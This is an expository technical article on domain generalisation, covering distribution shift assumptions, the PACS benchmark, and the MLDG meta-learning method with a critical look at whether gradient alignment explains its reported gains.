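# Meta-learning and tilted empirical risk minimisation for domain generalisation

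## The problem of generalising to an unseen domain

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several known distributions so that it works on another that contributed no training data. It arises in supervised learning, which fits a predictor to examples with known answers. Standard theory there assumes that the predictor will be used on cases from the same distribution as its training examples. This assumption often fails in practice. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, describe how a diagnostic score can work well at the hospital that developed it and much worse at another, because the second hospital handles specimens differently or its patients differ in diet, environment or genes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, mention self-driving cars that struggle in unfamiliar light and weather.

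Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for generalising to an unseen domain. Meta-learning holds out some of the known distributions during training and favours updates that also improve performance on them. Tilted empirical risk minimisation replaces the average loss with an exponentially weighted one in which high losses count for more. Both methods use the same few definitions and need some assumption about how the new distribution relates to the known ones.

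### Domains, risk and the pooled average

A *domain* is one probability distribution $P_d(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. Photographs of animals, together with the animals' names, would be one domain, and pencil sketches of the same animals another. The *source domains*, numbered 1 to $m$, supply the labelled training data. The *target domain* $T$ is the unseen one on which the model must finally perform. For a predictor $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as predictions get worse, the *domain risk* is the expected loss on one domain:

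$$R_d(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, define domain generalisation as finding a predictor with minimum error on a test domain that is unavailable during training and whose distribution differs from that of every source domain. The aim is therefore a small test risk $R_T(\theta)$, but the training data can only be used to estimate the source risks $R_1, \dots, R_m$.

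The simplest course is to ignore the differences between domains. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) pools the source data and minimises the average loss over all $n = n_1 + \dots + n_m$ examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \ell(f_\theta(x_i^d), y_i^d) \;=\; \min_\theta \; \sum_{d=1}^{m} \frac{n_d}{n}\,\hat R_d(\theta),$$

where $\hat R_d$ is the average loss on the examples of domain $d$ alone. As the second form makes plain, a domain counts in proportion to its size, and a large one can drown out a small one.

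### PACS and the leave-one-domain-out test

A convenient example is PACS, an image dataset from *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017). Its four domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. It holds 9,991 images, and every domain has the same seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). Li and colleagues thought earlier benchmarks, which used only photographs, were too easy. To measure this, they compared the accuracy of models trained and tested on the same domain with that of models trained on the other domains and tested on that one. The gap averaged 20.2% on PACS, against 10.0% on VLCS, an older benchmark of four photo collections. They also had a practical motive, since photographs are plentiful but there may not be enough sketches, or enough paintings in a given style, to train a good model.

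A leave-one-domain-out test on PACS consists of four runs, each with a different style as the target. In one run, the source domains are the photographs, paintings and cartoons, 6,062 images in all, and the target is the 3,929 sketches, which are not used in training. Researchers usually report the mean of the four accuracies. They must also use only the source data to make choices such as the learning rate; Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of the source images for this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that researchers who do not report how they made such choices may have used the target data, in which case the target was not really unseen.

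The domains differ in size. By the image counts in *Fuse and Attend* (2022), sketches make up 47% of the pooled source data when photographs are the target, and plain ERM gives them that share of the weight. Li and colleagues instead weight the three source domains equally in their training objective. The table below gives the accuracy of a network trained on all source domains together, without any method for handling the domain shift. Li and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image network, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the larger ResNet-50.

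| Target domain | Images | AlexNet, Li and colleagues (%) | ResNet-50, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | 87.7 | 97.8 |
| Art painting | 2,048 | 63.3 | 88.1 |
| Cartoon | 2,344 | 63.1 | 77.9 |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 54.1 | 79.1 |

Photographs are the easiest target by a wide margin, but the accuracy on them overstates how well the method generalises. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs, so the photographs in PACS were new to them only in a narrow sense. Sketches were the hardest target in 2017, but are no harder than cartoons for the larger network.

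### What the learner may use

Two neighbouring problems give the learner more to work with. In *domain adaptation*, data from the target domain are available during training, most often inputs without labels: the developer would have the sketches, though not the names of what they depict. In *few-shot learning* a handful of labelled target examples arrive, perhaps five named sketches per class, and the model trains a little further on them before the test. Domain generalisation allows neither. Li and colleagues call it a zero-shot problem for this reason, since the test on the target comes at once, with no further learning. (Zero-shot learning as Wang and colleagues use the term is something else again: there the classes themselves are new, whereas in PACS a model meets the same seven classes in a new style.)

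The line between domain generalisation and domain adaptation is less sharp than these definitions suggest. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) uses no target data in training, but its predictor takes an unlabelled sample from the target domain as well as the input being labelled. The label it predicts for one sketch can therefore depend on what the other sketches look like. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places this technique between adaptation and generalisation, along with test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to the unlabelled test inputs.

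### Two ways for a distribution to change

A joint distribution factors as $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, and two domains can differ in either factor. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the relation of label to input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Under *concept shift*, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. The two shifts can occur together, and Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, object that many methods for domain generalisation assume only covariate shift.

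PACS comes close to pure covariate shift, because a giraffe keeps its label when pencil lines replace photographic texture. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or blue with two possible labels, was designed to exhibit concept shift. In the usual source domains, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, but in the target domain the link between colour and label reverses. The most likely label for the same red digit therefore differs between source and target. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained a model by ERM and tested it on the reversed domain, its accuracy was 10.0%, far worse than random guessing, because it had learned to rely on colour, which predicted the label well in every source domain.

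### Why the problem has no solution without an assumption

Suppose that in all the source domains cows stand on grass and camels stand on sand, without exception. Let $u$ be the animal (0 for cow, 1 for camel) and $v$ the ground (0 for grass, 1 for sand), so that $u = v = y$ in every source image. The target domain contains only cows on sand and camels on grass. Two such targets are possible. In $T_1$ the label follows the animal, $y = u$, and in $T_2$ it follows the ground, $y = v$. Both agree with all the source data, their images are identical, and their labels are opposite on every image. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, any predictor $f$ therefore satisfies

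$$R_{T_1}(f) + R_{T_2}(f) = 1,$$

because each answer it gives is right in exactly one of the two. No predictor can have a risk below one half on both. More source images do not help, and neither do more source domains of the same kind.

The label refers to the animal, but that knowledge comes from outside the data, so a developer who builds it into the model is making an assumption.

Unlabelled images from the target would not solve this problem. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric version of the example, in which a learner has to choose between projecting points onto the horizontal axis and the vertical axis. The two options differ only in how the target is labelled, so the learner cannot choose between them using labelled source data and unlabelled target data, however much of it there is. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) gives a more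 general result, that a learner with complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs cannot even estimate the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless assumptions about the shift single out one labelling $P_T(y \mid x)$.

Covariate shift alone is too weak an assumption to do this. The rule "label by the animal" holds in the sources and in $T_1$, and the rule "label by the ground" holds in the sources and in $T_2$, so both targets satisfy covariate shift. The example lacks overlap between the sources and the target. If every kind of input in the target also occurred in the sources, the source labels would determine the target labels. But the sources contain no cows on sand, just as a set of photographs, paintings and cartoons contains no sketches.

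The theory of domain adaptation reaches a similar conclusion. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), success requires that one predictor do well on both source and target, and that the two sets of inputs be close in a distance that depends on the class of predictors. Assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for either condition. Wang and colleagues define this distance as the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The animal rule and the ground rule never disagree on the source images and always disagree on the target images, so the distance is 1, the largest possible.

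Dwork and colleagues respond by lowering the goal. From a class of candidate predictors they keep each one whose error is at most $\beta$ on every source domain, call the surviving set $\mathcal{F}(\beta)$, and ask only that the learned predictor $\hat f$ do about as well on the target as the worst survivor:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(\hat f) \;\le\; \max_{g \in \mathcal{F}(\beta)} \mathrm{err}_T(g) + \varepsilon.$$

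This guarantee is substantial if the sources eliminate every candidate that would fail on the target. In the example, both rules remain and one of them is wrong on every target image, so the guarantee is empty. Dwork and colleagues accept that as the right outcome.

Any method for generalising to an unseen target domain has to assume some link between the target and the source domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable, and argue that a developer can only find out later whether they chose well.

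### Three assumptions that can fill the gap

The target may be a *mixture of the source domains*, which means that $P_T = \sum_d \lambda_d P_d$ for some unknown proportions $\lambda_d \ge 0$ that sum to one. Risk is linear in the distribution, so

$$R_T(\theta) = \sum_d \lambda_d R_d(\theta) \;\le\; \max_d R_d(\theta),$$

and the worst a target can do is equal the highest risk among the source domains, the *worst-domain loss*. For PACS, such a target would be an album of photographs, paintings and cartoons in unfamiliar proportions. It could not contain a sketch, just as no mixture of the cow and camel domains contains a cow on sand.

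Blanchard and colleagues assume that the source domains and the target are drawn independently from a *distribution over domains*, $\mu$. In their medical application, each patient is a domain (a distribution of cells in a blood sample), and a new patient is another draw from the same population. Both the inputs and the labelling may differ between domains. The goal is to minimise the average risk, $\mathbb{E}_{P_T \sim \mu}[R_T]$, so the risk on a particular target can still be high. Under this assumption, a target that breaks a pattern found in every source domain, as cows on sand do, is unlikely but possible. Because the draws are interchangeable, the probability that all $m$ source domains show a pattern and the target breaks it is at most $1/(m+1)$, or one in four with three source domains, as in PACS.

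The target may instead *continue a change seen across the source domains*. The sources then have an order, often in time, and the pattern of change from each domain to the next also holds from the last source to the target. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (2023) formalises this pattern as a single map from any domain's data to the next domain's, and acknowledges that there would be no pattern to capture if the environment varied arbitrarily. *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder* (2022) requires consecutive domains to differ by a bounded amount, and allows both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ to drift. *Evolving Domain Generalization* (2022) uses a common test case, handwritten digits rotated to successive angles.

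Continuation reaches targets that mixtures cannot. If 90% of the cows stand on grass in the first source domain and 80% in the second, continuing the trend gives 70% in the target, while every mixture stays between 80% and 90%. Krueger and colleagues also reach such targets, without ordering the domains, by allowing some of the weights $\lambda_d$ to be negative. Weights of −1 and 2 on these two domains also give 70%, but some combinations contain negative probabilities and describe no real distribution. They assume that the target differs from the sources in the same directions as the sources differ from one another, though perhaps by more. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) replaces the single time axis with an arbitrary continuous space of domains. PACS has no dates, but Li and colleagues arrange its styles on a scale of visual abstraction, from photographs to sketches.

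## Training on simulated domain shifts

A learner can run a leave-one-domain-out test during training, using only the source domains. Suppose the sources are photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the target is sketches. The learner can take a step on the photographs and paintings, measure how that step changed its loss on the cartoons, and adjust its parameters accordingly. This split is called a *simulated shift*. The photographs and paintings are the *meta-train domains* and the cartoons are the *meta-test domain*, though the roles may change at the next step. The names come from meta-learning, in which a model trains on many learning problems to do better on the next one.

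### MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the scheme that later work adapted to domains. Their method, MAML, addresses few-shot learning. It assumes a supply of related tasks; one task might be to tell apart five kinds of object after a single labelled picture of each. Starting from parameters $\theta$, MAML takes a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the few examples of task $i$,

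$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta),$$

and then measures the loss of $\theta_i'$ on further examples of the same task. It changes the starting point $\theta$ so as to lower this second loss over many tasks:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big).$$

Training produces a starting point from which one or a few gradient steps on a handful of labelled examples from a new task greatly improve performance on that task. Domain generalisation doesn't allow these steps because the user has no labelled examples from the new domain.

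### The MLDG update

Li, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generalize*, kept MAML's trial step and gave it a different purpose. (They are the group that built PACS.) Their method, MLDG, short for meta-learning domain generalization, repeats four operations:

1. Split the source domains at random into meta-train and meta-test domains, and draw a batch of examples from each.
2. Compute the meta-train loss $F(\theta)$ and take the *inner step*, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha F'(\theta)$, where $F'$ is the gradient of $F$.
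3. Compute the meta-test loss at the new parameters, $G(\theta')$.
4. Return to $\theta$ and update it, with learning rate $\gamma$, to lower the sum of the two losses.

The objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta \; F(\theta) + \beta\, G\big(\theta - \alpha F'(\theta)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the meta-test loss. After training, the developer applies $\theta$ to the target domain directly, with no further step. MLDG thus measures the meta-test loss at $\theta'$ but delivers $\theta$.

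In each iteration of MLDG, as *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes it, one random domain is the meta-test domain and all the others are meta-train domains. $F$ and $G$ are averages of domain losses, so a small domain counts as much as a large one. With three sources and $\beta = 1$, the meta-test domain has weight 1 in each iteration and the other two have weight ½ each, but the weights even out over many random splits. So even without an inner step ($\alpha = 0$), MLDG differs from ERM, which weights domains by size.

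### Second derivatives, and the version without them

To update $\theta$, the learner needs the gradient of $G(\theta')$ with respect to $\theta$. But $\theta'$ depends on $\theta$ in two ways, directly and through $F'(\theta)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, G(\theta') = \big(I - \alpha H_F(\theta)\big)\, G'(\theta').$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_F$ is the Hessian of $F$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the meta-train gradient changes as the parameters move. Software computes the product of the Hessian with a vector, which requires an extra backward pass through the network but avoids writing out the huge matrix. This still adds considerable time. In a 2020 test by Li and colleagues, 3,000 iterations on PACS with a ResNet-18 network took 11 minutes with pooled training and 50 minutes with MLDG.

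First-order versions treat $F'(\theta)$ as a constant. The factor $I - \alpha H_F$ becomes $I$, and the update direction reduces to $F'(\theta) + \beta G'(\theta')$, the sum of two ordinary gradients taken at different points. According to *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), this introduces an irreducible bias into the gradient of MAML. The loss of accuracy can be small. On MiniImagenet, a standard few-shot image test, Finn and colleagues measured 48.07% for first-order MAML and 48.70% for the full method, each with a margin of error of almost two points. The first-order version made the network computation about a third faster. They suggest the loss of accuracy is small partly because ReLU networks are almost linear over short distances, which would make second derivatives close to zero.

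### The trial step as a reward for gradient alignment

For a small inner step, a first-order Taylor expansion shows what the trial step adds to the objective. A function changes, to first order, by the dot product of its gradient with the displacement. The displacement here is $-\alpha F'(\theta)$, so

$$G\big(\theta - \alpha F'(\theta)\big) \approx G(\theta) - \alpha\, F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta),$$

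with an error of order $\alpha^2$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta).$$

The first two terms are a weighted sum of losses, as in ordinary training. The third rewards *gradient alignment* by lowering the objective when the dot product of the two gradients is positive, which means that a small gradient step that lowers the loss on the meta-train domains also lowers it on the meta-test domain. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not coordinate the domains in this way and can lower the total loss by concentrating on whichever domain is easiest.

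In a model with two parameters, a meta-train gradient of $(1, 2)$ and an inner step size of 0.1 move the parameters by $(-0.1, -0.2)$ and lower the meta-train loss by about 0.5. If the meta-test gradient is $(1, -2)$, the dot product is $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot (-2) = -3$ and the meta-test loss rises by about 0.3. The two gradients have the same sign for the first parameter and opposite signs for the second, where the step is larger. If the meta-test gradient is instead $(1, 0.5)$, the dot product is 2 and the meta-test loss falls by about 0.2. If $\beta = 1$ and $F(\theta)$ and $G(\theta)$ are the same in both cases, the MLDG objective is about 0.5 lower in the second.

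The reward also affects training at points where ordinary training would stop. At a minimum of $F + G$ the two gradients cancel, so $G' = -F'$ and the dot product is $-\lVert F'\rVert^2$. The third term then penalises the length of the gradients. It favours parameters at which each domain's gradient is zero over those at which the two gradients are nonzero but cancel.

To increase alignment, the learner has to follow the gradient of the dot product, which is

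$$\nabla_\theta \big(F'\cdot G'\big) = H_F\, G' + H_G\, F'.$$

Both parts contain second derivatives, and full MLDG uses both. The first-order version drops $H_F G'$ but keeps $H_G F'$, because it still evaluates the meta-test gradient at $\theta'$, where $G'(\theta') \approx G'(\theta) - \alpha H_G F'(\theta)$. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) worked this out in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* for MAML with batches from a single task. The two parts have the same expected value, so the first-order version retains half of the push towards alignment, with a coefficient of $\alpha$ instead of $2\alpha$. The argument carries over to MLDG with random splits, since when two domains fall on opposite sides of a split, either is equally likely to be on the meta-test side. Reptile, an even simpler method that trains on a task for several steps and moves the starting point towards the result,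 contains the same term with a different weight, as *Task Vector Descent* (2026) also notes.

Li and colleagues derived two variants from these ideas. MLDG-GC replaces the dot product in the expanded objective with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that their direction counts and their length does not:

$$F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, \frac{F'(\theta)\cdot G'(\theta)}{\lVert F'(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert G'(\theta)\rVert}.$$

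MLDG-GN is based on the idea that a model that has learned the meta-train domains well should need no further change for the meta-test domains. It minimises $F(\theta) + \beta \lVert G'(\theta - \alpha F'(\theta))\rVert^2$, which penalises the size of the meta-test loss's gradient instead of the loss itself. This gradient is also small on a plateau where the loss is high, so Li and colleagues start MLDG-GN from a model already trained on the pooled data.

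### The original experiments on classification

Li and colleagues began with an artificial problem with a known answer. They made nine domains, each with two classes of points in the plane, by bending a diagonal boundary differently for each one. They trained a small network on eight domains and used the ninth as the target. Pooled training produced a boundary that curved in the bottom left corner, whereas MLDG and both variants produced almost straight ones. The setting suits the method because every domain deviates randomly from one shared rule.

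For PACS, they trained AlexNet for 45,000 iterations on batches of 64 images. They set $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.0005 and $\beta$ to 1, and selected the final model on a validation set. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each target. In the "last layers only" column, MLDG trains only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

| Target domain | Pooled training | MLDG, $\alpha = 0$ | MLDG, last layers only | Full MLDG | MLDG-GC | MLDG-GN |
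|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 86.67 | 86.67 | 88.30 | 88.00 | 86.79 | 87.88 |
| Art painting | 64.91 | 64.37 | 65.54 | 66.23 | 64.71 | 63.64 |
| Cartoon | 64.28 | 65.39 | 66.37 | 66.88 | 65.30 | 63.47 |
| Sketch | 53.08 | 55.29 | 55.34 | 58.96 | 56.92 | 54.94 |
| Mean | 67.24 | 67.93 | 68.89 | 70.01 | 68.43 | 67.48 |

Full MLDG averaged 2.8 points higher than pooled training. More than half of that gain came from the sketch target, where accuracy rose from 53.08% to 58.96%. MLDG's mean was also above the 69.21% of the best earlier method, the same group's network with domain-specific parameters, though that network was slightly better on cartoons and 1.5 points better on photographs. MLDG needed no change to the architecture.

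The $\alpha = 0$ column shows the effect of removing the inner step. This version uses the same splits and domain weighting as full MLDG but measures both losses at $\theta$, so the alignment reward vanishes. Its mean of 67.93% is close to that of pooled training, so Li and colleagues conclude that MLDG's benefit comes from the meta-optimisation. On sketches, however, MLDG gained 2.2 points even without the inner step, which is over a third of its total improvement there.

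The PACS tables give no error bars or number of runs. The group's earlier paper, which introduced PACS, also reported AlexNet with pooled training, so comparing the two papers gives a rough idea of the variation. This baseline's accuracy differs between them by 1.0 to 1.6 points on each target, although the means differ by only 0.2. The settings may not have been identical, so this is not a proper measure of random variation. But the inner step's gains over $\alpha = 0$ on photographs, paintings and cartoons (1.3, 1.9 and 1.5 points) are about the same size as these differences, and only the 3.7-point gain on sketches is clearly larger.

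### Cart-pole and mountain car

MLDG also applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The domains are environments with the same goal but different physics, and the loss is the negative of the reward. To measure the meta-test loss, the agent has to run new episodes with the parameters from the inner step.

In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, earning one point per time step, up to 200. Li and colleagues built nine environments with different pole lengths, and another nine that varied both pole length and cart mass. In mountain car, a car whose engine is too weak to climb a hill directly has to build up momentum on the opposite slope, and the agent loses one point per step. The nine mountain car environments have hills of different heights. Each experiment used six environments as sources and three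 as targets, and each MLDG iteration split the sources into groups of four and two. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

The comparison included pooled training, training on a single random source for the same total number of games, and Undo-Bias. Undo-Bias is an older method that learns a shared component and a correction for each source, then applies only the shared component to the target. Mountain-car scores leave out failed games, in which the agent had not reached the top after 20,000 steps.

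| Method | Cart-pole score, pole length varies | Cart-pole score, length and mass vary | Mountain car, share of games failed | Mountain car, score in other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random source | 133.74 ± 6.79 | 98.22 ± 20.35 | 0.55 ± 0.07 | −191.07 ± 3.01 |
| Pooled training | 97.39 ± 73.49 | 144.21 ± 9.23 | 0.05 ± 0.02 | −141.35 ± 2.64 |
| Undo-Bias | 113.52 ± 11.65 | 150.46 ± 17.59 | 0.08 ± 0.04 | −124.48 ± 3.22 |
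| MLDG | 165.34 ± 3.38 | 170.81 ± 9.90 | 0.05 ± 0.02 | −125.73 ± 2.76 |
| MLDG-GC | 129.56 ± 2.51 | 147.76 ± 4.41 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −311.80 ± 3.92 |
| MLDG-GN | 175.25 ± 3.16 | 164.97 ± 8.45 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | none |

These results have error margins and are in some ways better evidence for MLDG than the PACS results. On cart-pole, MLDG beat every earlier method in both settings. When only the pole length varied, pooled training was too erratic for a useful comparison, but MLDG also scored more than 30 points above the agent trained on one source. MLDG's advantage was smaller on mountain car, where it failed as often as pooled training but reached the top about 16 steps sooner. Undo-Bias was as fast as MLDG there and failed slightly more often.

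The original MLDG objective performed well on all the problems, but its variants did not. MLDG-GN had the best score on cart-pole when only the pole length varied, but failed every game of mountain car. This may be because its objective does not depend on the level of the meta-test loss, but Li and colleagues did not investigate. MLDG-GC never failed at mountain car but needed about 312 steps per game, compared with 126 for MLDG, and on cart-pole with varying pole length it did no better than training on one random source.

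### Whether alignment can explain the gain on PACS

The algebra correctly shows that MLDG rewards gradient alignment, but it does not show that alignment produced the higher accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $\beta = 1$, the reward enters the PACS objective with a coefficient of 0.0005. In the two-parameter example, the inner step would then raise the meta-test loss by 0.0015 instead of 0.3, or lower it by 0.001 instead of 0.2. A model that guesses evenly among seven classes has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. Even a reward of 0.1 would need a dot product of 200, which requires two perfectly aligned gradients of length 14. This is possible, but Li and colleagues do not report the length of their gradients, and nothing else in the paper shows that they were this large.

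A term with a small value can still have a large effect on training, because the updates depend on its gradient. In a direction where the meta-train loss has curvature $\lambda$, the factor $I - \alpha H_F$ multiplies the meta-test gradient by $1 - \alpha\lambda$. A curvature of 20 reduces the gradient in that direction by 1%. Plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss with $\gamma = 0.0005$ remains stable up to a curvature of $2/\gamma = 4{,}000$, and at half that limit the correction would be as large as the gradient itself. The effect could therefore be anything from negligible to strong, depending on the curvature, which Li and colleagues did not measure. Large networks also have many parameter settings with almost the same pooled loss, and a weak but persistent effect could determine which of them training reaches.

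The preference can accumulate only to a limited extent, though. The learning rates add up to about 22 over 45,000 updates, so the alignment term itself moves the parameters by at most about $22 \times 0.0005 = 0.011$ times the average length of $\nabla(F'\cdot G')$. If Finn and colleagues are right that second derivatives are mostly near zero, that length is also small, because every term in the gradient contains a second derivative. Nichol and colleagues found that the weight of the alignment term relative to the ordinary gradient grows in proportion to the step size and to the number of inner steps. MLDG on PACS took one inner step with a step size of 0.0005, a twentieth of the 0.01 that Finn and colleagues used in their simplest experiment.

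The cosine in MLDG-GC lies between −1 and 1, so if this variant used the same $\alpha$, its extra term could vary by at most 0.001. Its mean accuracy was still half a point above that of $\alpha = 0$. Either a very weak preference for alignment raises accuracy by half a point, or differences of this size arise by chance. If gradient direction were what mattered, MLDG-GC should have matched full MLDG, because it rewards direction most explicitly, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

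Chance might account for part of the 2.1 points between $\alpha = 0$ and full MLDG. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, report a margin of ±0.6 points for MLDG's PACS accuracy over five trials with a larger network, and single runs would vary more. With that much noise, a gain of 2.1 points is suggestive but far from decisive. Repeated runs at several values of $\alpha$ would test more directly whether alignment causes the gain. If it does, accuracy should rise as the inner step grows, at least until the Taylor expansion stops being accurate. Li and colleagues report results only for $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.0005$.

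Li and colleagues' 2020 follow-up repeats the Taylor argument and tests one consequence of it. They attached a second classifier to the network, trained it to recognise which domain an image came from, and then switched to training on the object classes. The domain classifier's loss ended up higher with MLDG than with pooled training, so the domains had become harder to tell apart from the network's features. This fits the alignment account, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment did not track the dot products, and other mechanisms could also make the features more alike. In the same paper, MLDG was more accurate than pooled training on the VLCS photo collections (72.3% vs 71.2%) but slightly less accurate at recognising actions from new camera angles (91.9% vs 92.2%).

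Shi and colleagues came closer to testing whether alignment causes better generalisation. Their method, Fish, takes small steps on one source domain after another, then moves the original parameters towards the end point. This approximates an explicit reward for gradient dot products between domains. In an artificial dataset of coloured shapes, the normalised dot products rose during training with Fish but not with ERM. In a version with ten source domains, Fish classified every target image correctly, while ERM performed at chance. When Shi and colleagues formed the batches at random instead of by domain, Fish's accuracy also fell to chance. Alignment between domains can therefore make a large difference, at least where colour misleads within each domain and shape does not.

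The same experiment gave a different result on PACS. Fish scored 85.5% with batches grouped by domain and 83.9% with random batches, while ERM scored 85.5%. Grouping by domain therefore improved Fish, but only to the level of the ERM baseline. Shi and colleagues also derived a version with an adjustable alignment reward, and report that changing the reward's strength made little difference. This could mean that a weak reward is enough or, equally, that the reward has little to do with the result.

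*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, 2023) objects that it is unclear which attributes become aligned when gradients match. *DGS-MLDG* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic speech, reports that MLDG often leaves the meta-train and meta-test gradients in conflict, which would be surprising if its reward for alignment were strong. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) formally analyses a similar inner and outer loop, under smoothness conditions that may not hold globally. It argues that such training finds parameters from which a step that improves the sources also improves the held-out domain. This is the aim of the objective, and the analysis does not establish how strongly a given $\alpha$ promotes it.

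The most awkward evidence for the alignment account comes from Qin, Lee and Tu (2026), in *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization*, who also worked on synthetic speech. They used first-order MLDG with $\alpha = 0.001$ and found that it did not consistently improve on ERM. Against pooled training on the same augmented recordings, it had the higher error rate in five of eight comparisons. They then added to the inner step a displacement of fixed length $\rho$ in the opposite direction, towards higher meta-train loss. The result is equivalent to an inner step of size

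$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \alpha - \frac{\rho}{\lVert F'(\theta)\rVert}.$$

This version was more accurate than MLDG in all eight comparisons, though with a single random seed. Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower sensitivity to small changes in the parameters. With their main setting of $\rho = 0.01$, the effective step is negative whenever the norm of the meta-train gradient is below 10, which also reverses the sign of the alignment term. If the norm was below 10 for most of training, this version mostly penalised the alignment that MLDG rewards.

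## What a simulated shift assumes about the real one

MLDG's objective contains nothing but source domains. A low value of it promises a low risk on the target only under three premises:

1. The source domains differ from one another in much the same way as the target differs from them.
2. There are enough source domains for a learner to find out which differences it should ignore.
3. Success on source domains held out during training carries over to a domain that took no part in it.

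Each premise can fail on its own. A hundred collections of photographs would be plenty of domains, but they would vary in lighting and camera, not in the ways a sketch differs from a photograph.

### Whether the practised shifts resemble the real one

The choice of split determines which shifts the model trains on. When sketches are the target domain in PACS, every split divides photographs, paintings and cartoons. Nearly all of these images have colour and filled surfaces, so no split simulates a shift to images that lack both.

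A more serious objection is that a cue that works in every source domain also works in every split of those domains. In the cow and camel example, a model that labels images by the ground has no loss on the meta-train or meta-test domains, whichever way they are split. During training, a step towards relying on the ground in the meta-train domains also lowers the meta-test loss, so the alignment term rewards it.

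Such perfect shortcuts may be rare, and simulated shifts can help with cues whose usefulness varies among the source domains. If 95% of the cows stand on grass in one source domain and 60% in another, a step towards relying on the ground helps the first domain much more than the second. A step towards relying on the animal's shape helps both, so it receives a larger alignment reward. Simulated shifts do not help with a cue that is equally useful in all the source domains but fails in the target.

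The size of the simulated shift also matters. In *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) survey methods for recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. They warn that if the meta-train and meta-test domains are too similar, the meta-test loss provides little useful supervision and the model may overfit. If the domains are too dissimilar, the model may fail to find any pattern that transfers, and its features may become unstable or specialise in one domain. The first warning fits the algebra of MLDG, because two nearly identical domains have nearly identical gradients, so almost any step that helps one helps the other, whichever features it strengthens. Lee and colleagues offer no measure of the right distance, and a developer can compare source domains only with one another, not with the target.

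Developers can also redefine what counts as a domain. DMG-Net, one of the methods in the survey, treats each camera as its own domain. It takes a gradient step on some cameras and measures the loss on others. This gives many more splits and suits a target of new cameras in similar places. However, the splits don't simulate a change of country or season if all the cameras recorded the same streets in the same month.

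### Generating domains that do not exist

If the source domains do not contain the right shift, a developer can try to manufacture it. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, search for the distribution near the source $P_0$ on which the model does worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\, D(P, P_0)\le r} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

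Adversarial augmentation methods alter each image to raise its loss, with a penalty for moving its features too far, and keep its label. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020) combines this with meta-learning by using the original images for the inner step and the altered ones for the meta-test loss.

Adversarial generation works with one source domain, so it does not need several that differ in the right way. It assumes instead that the target lies within the distance $r$, as measured by the developer's choice of $D$, and that the alterations leave the label correct. The worst distribution within that distance may look unlike any data a user will encounter, but training on it can still help if it breaks the same shortcuts as the target. That is plausible for modest changes of texture or colour and much less so for a jump from photographs to sketches.

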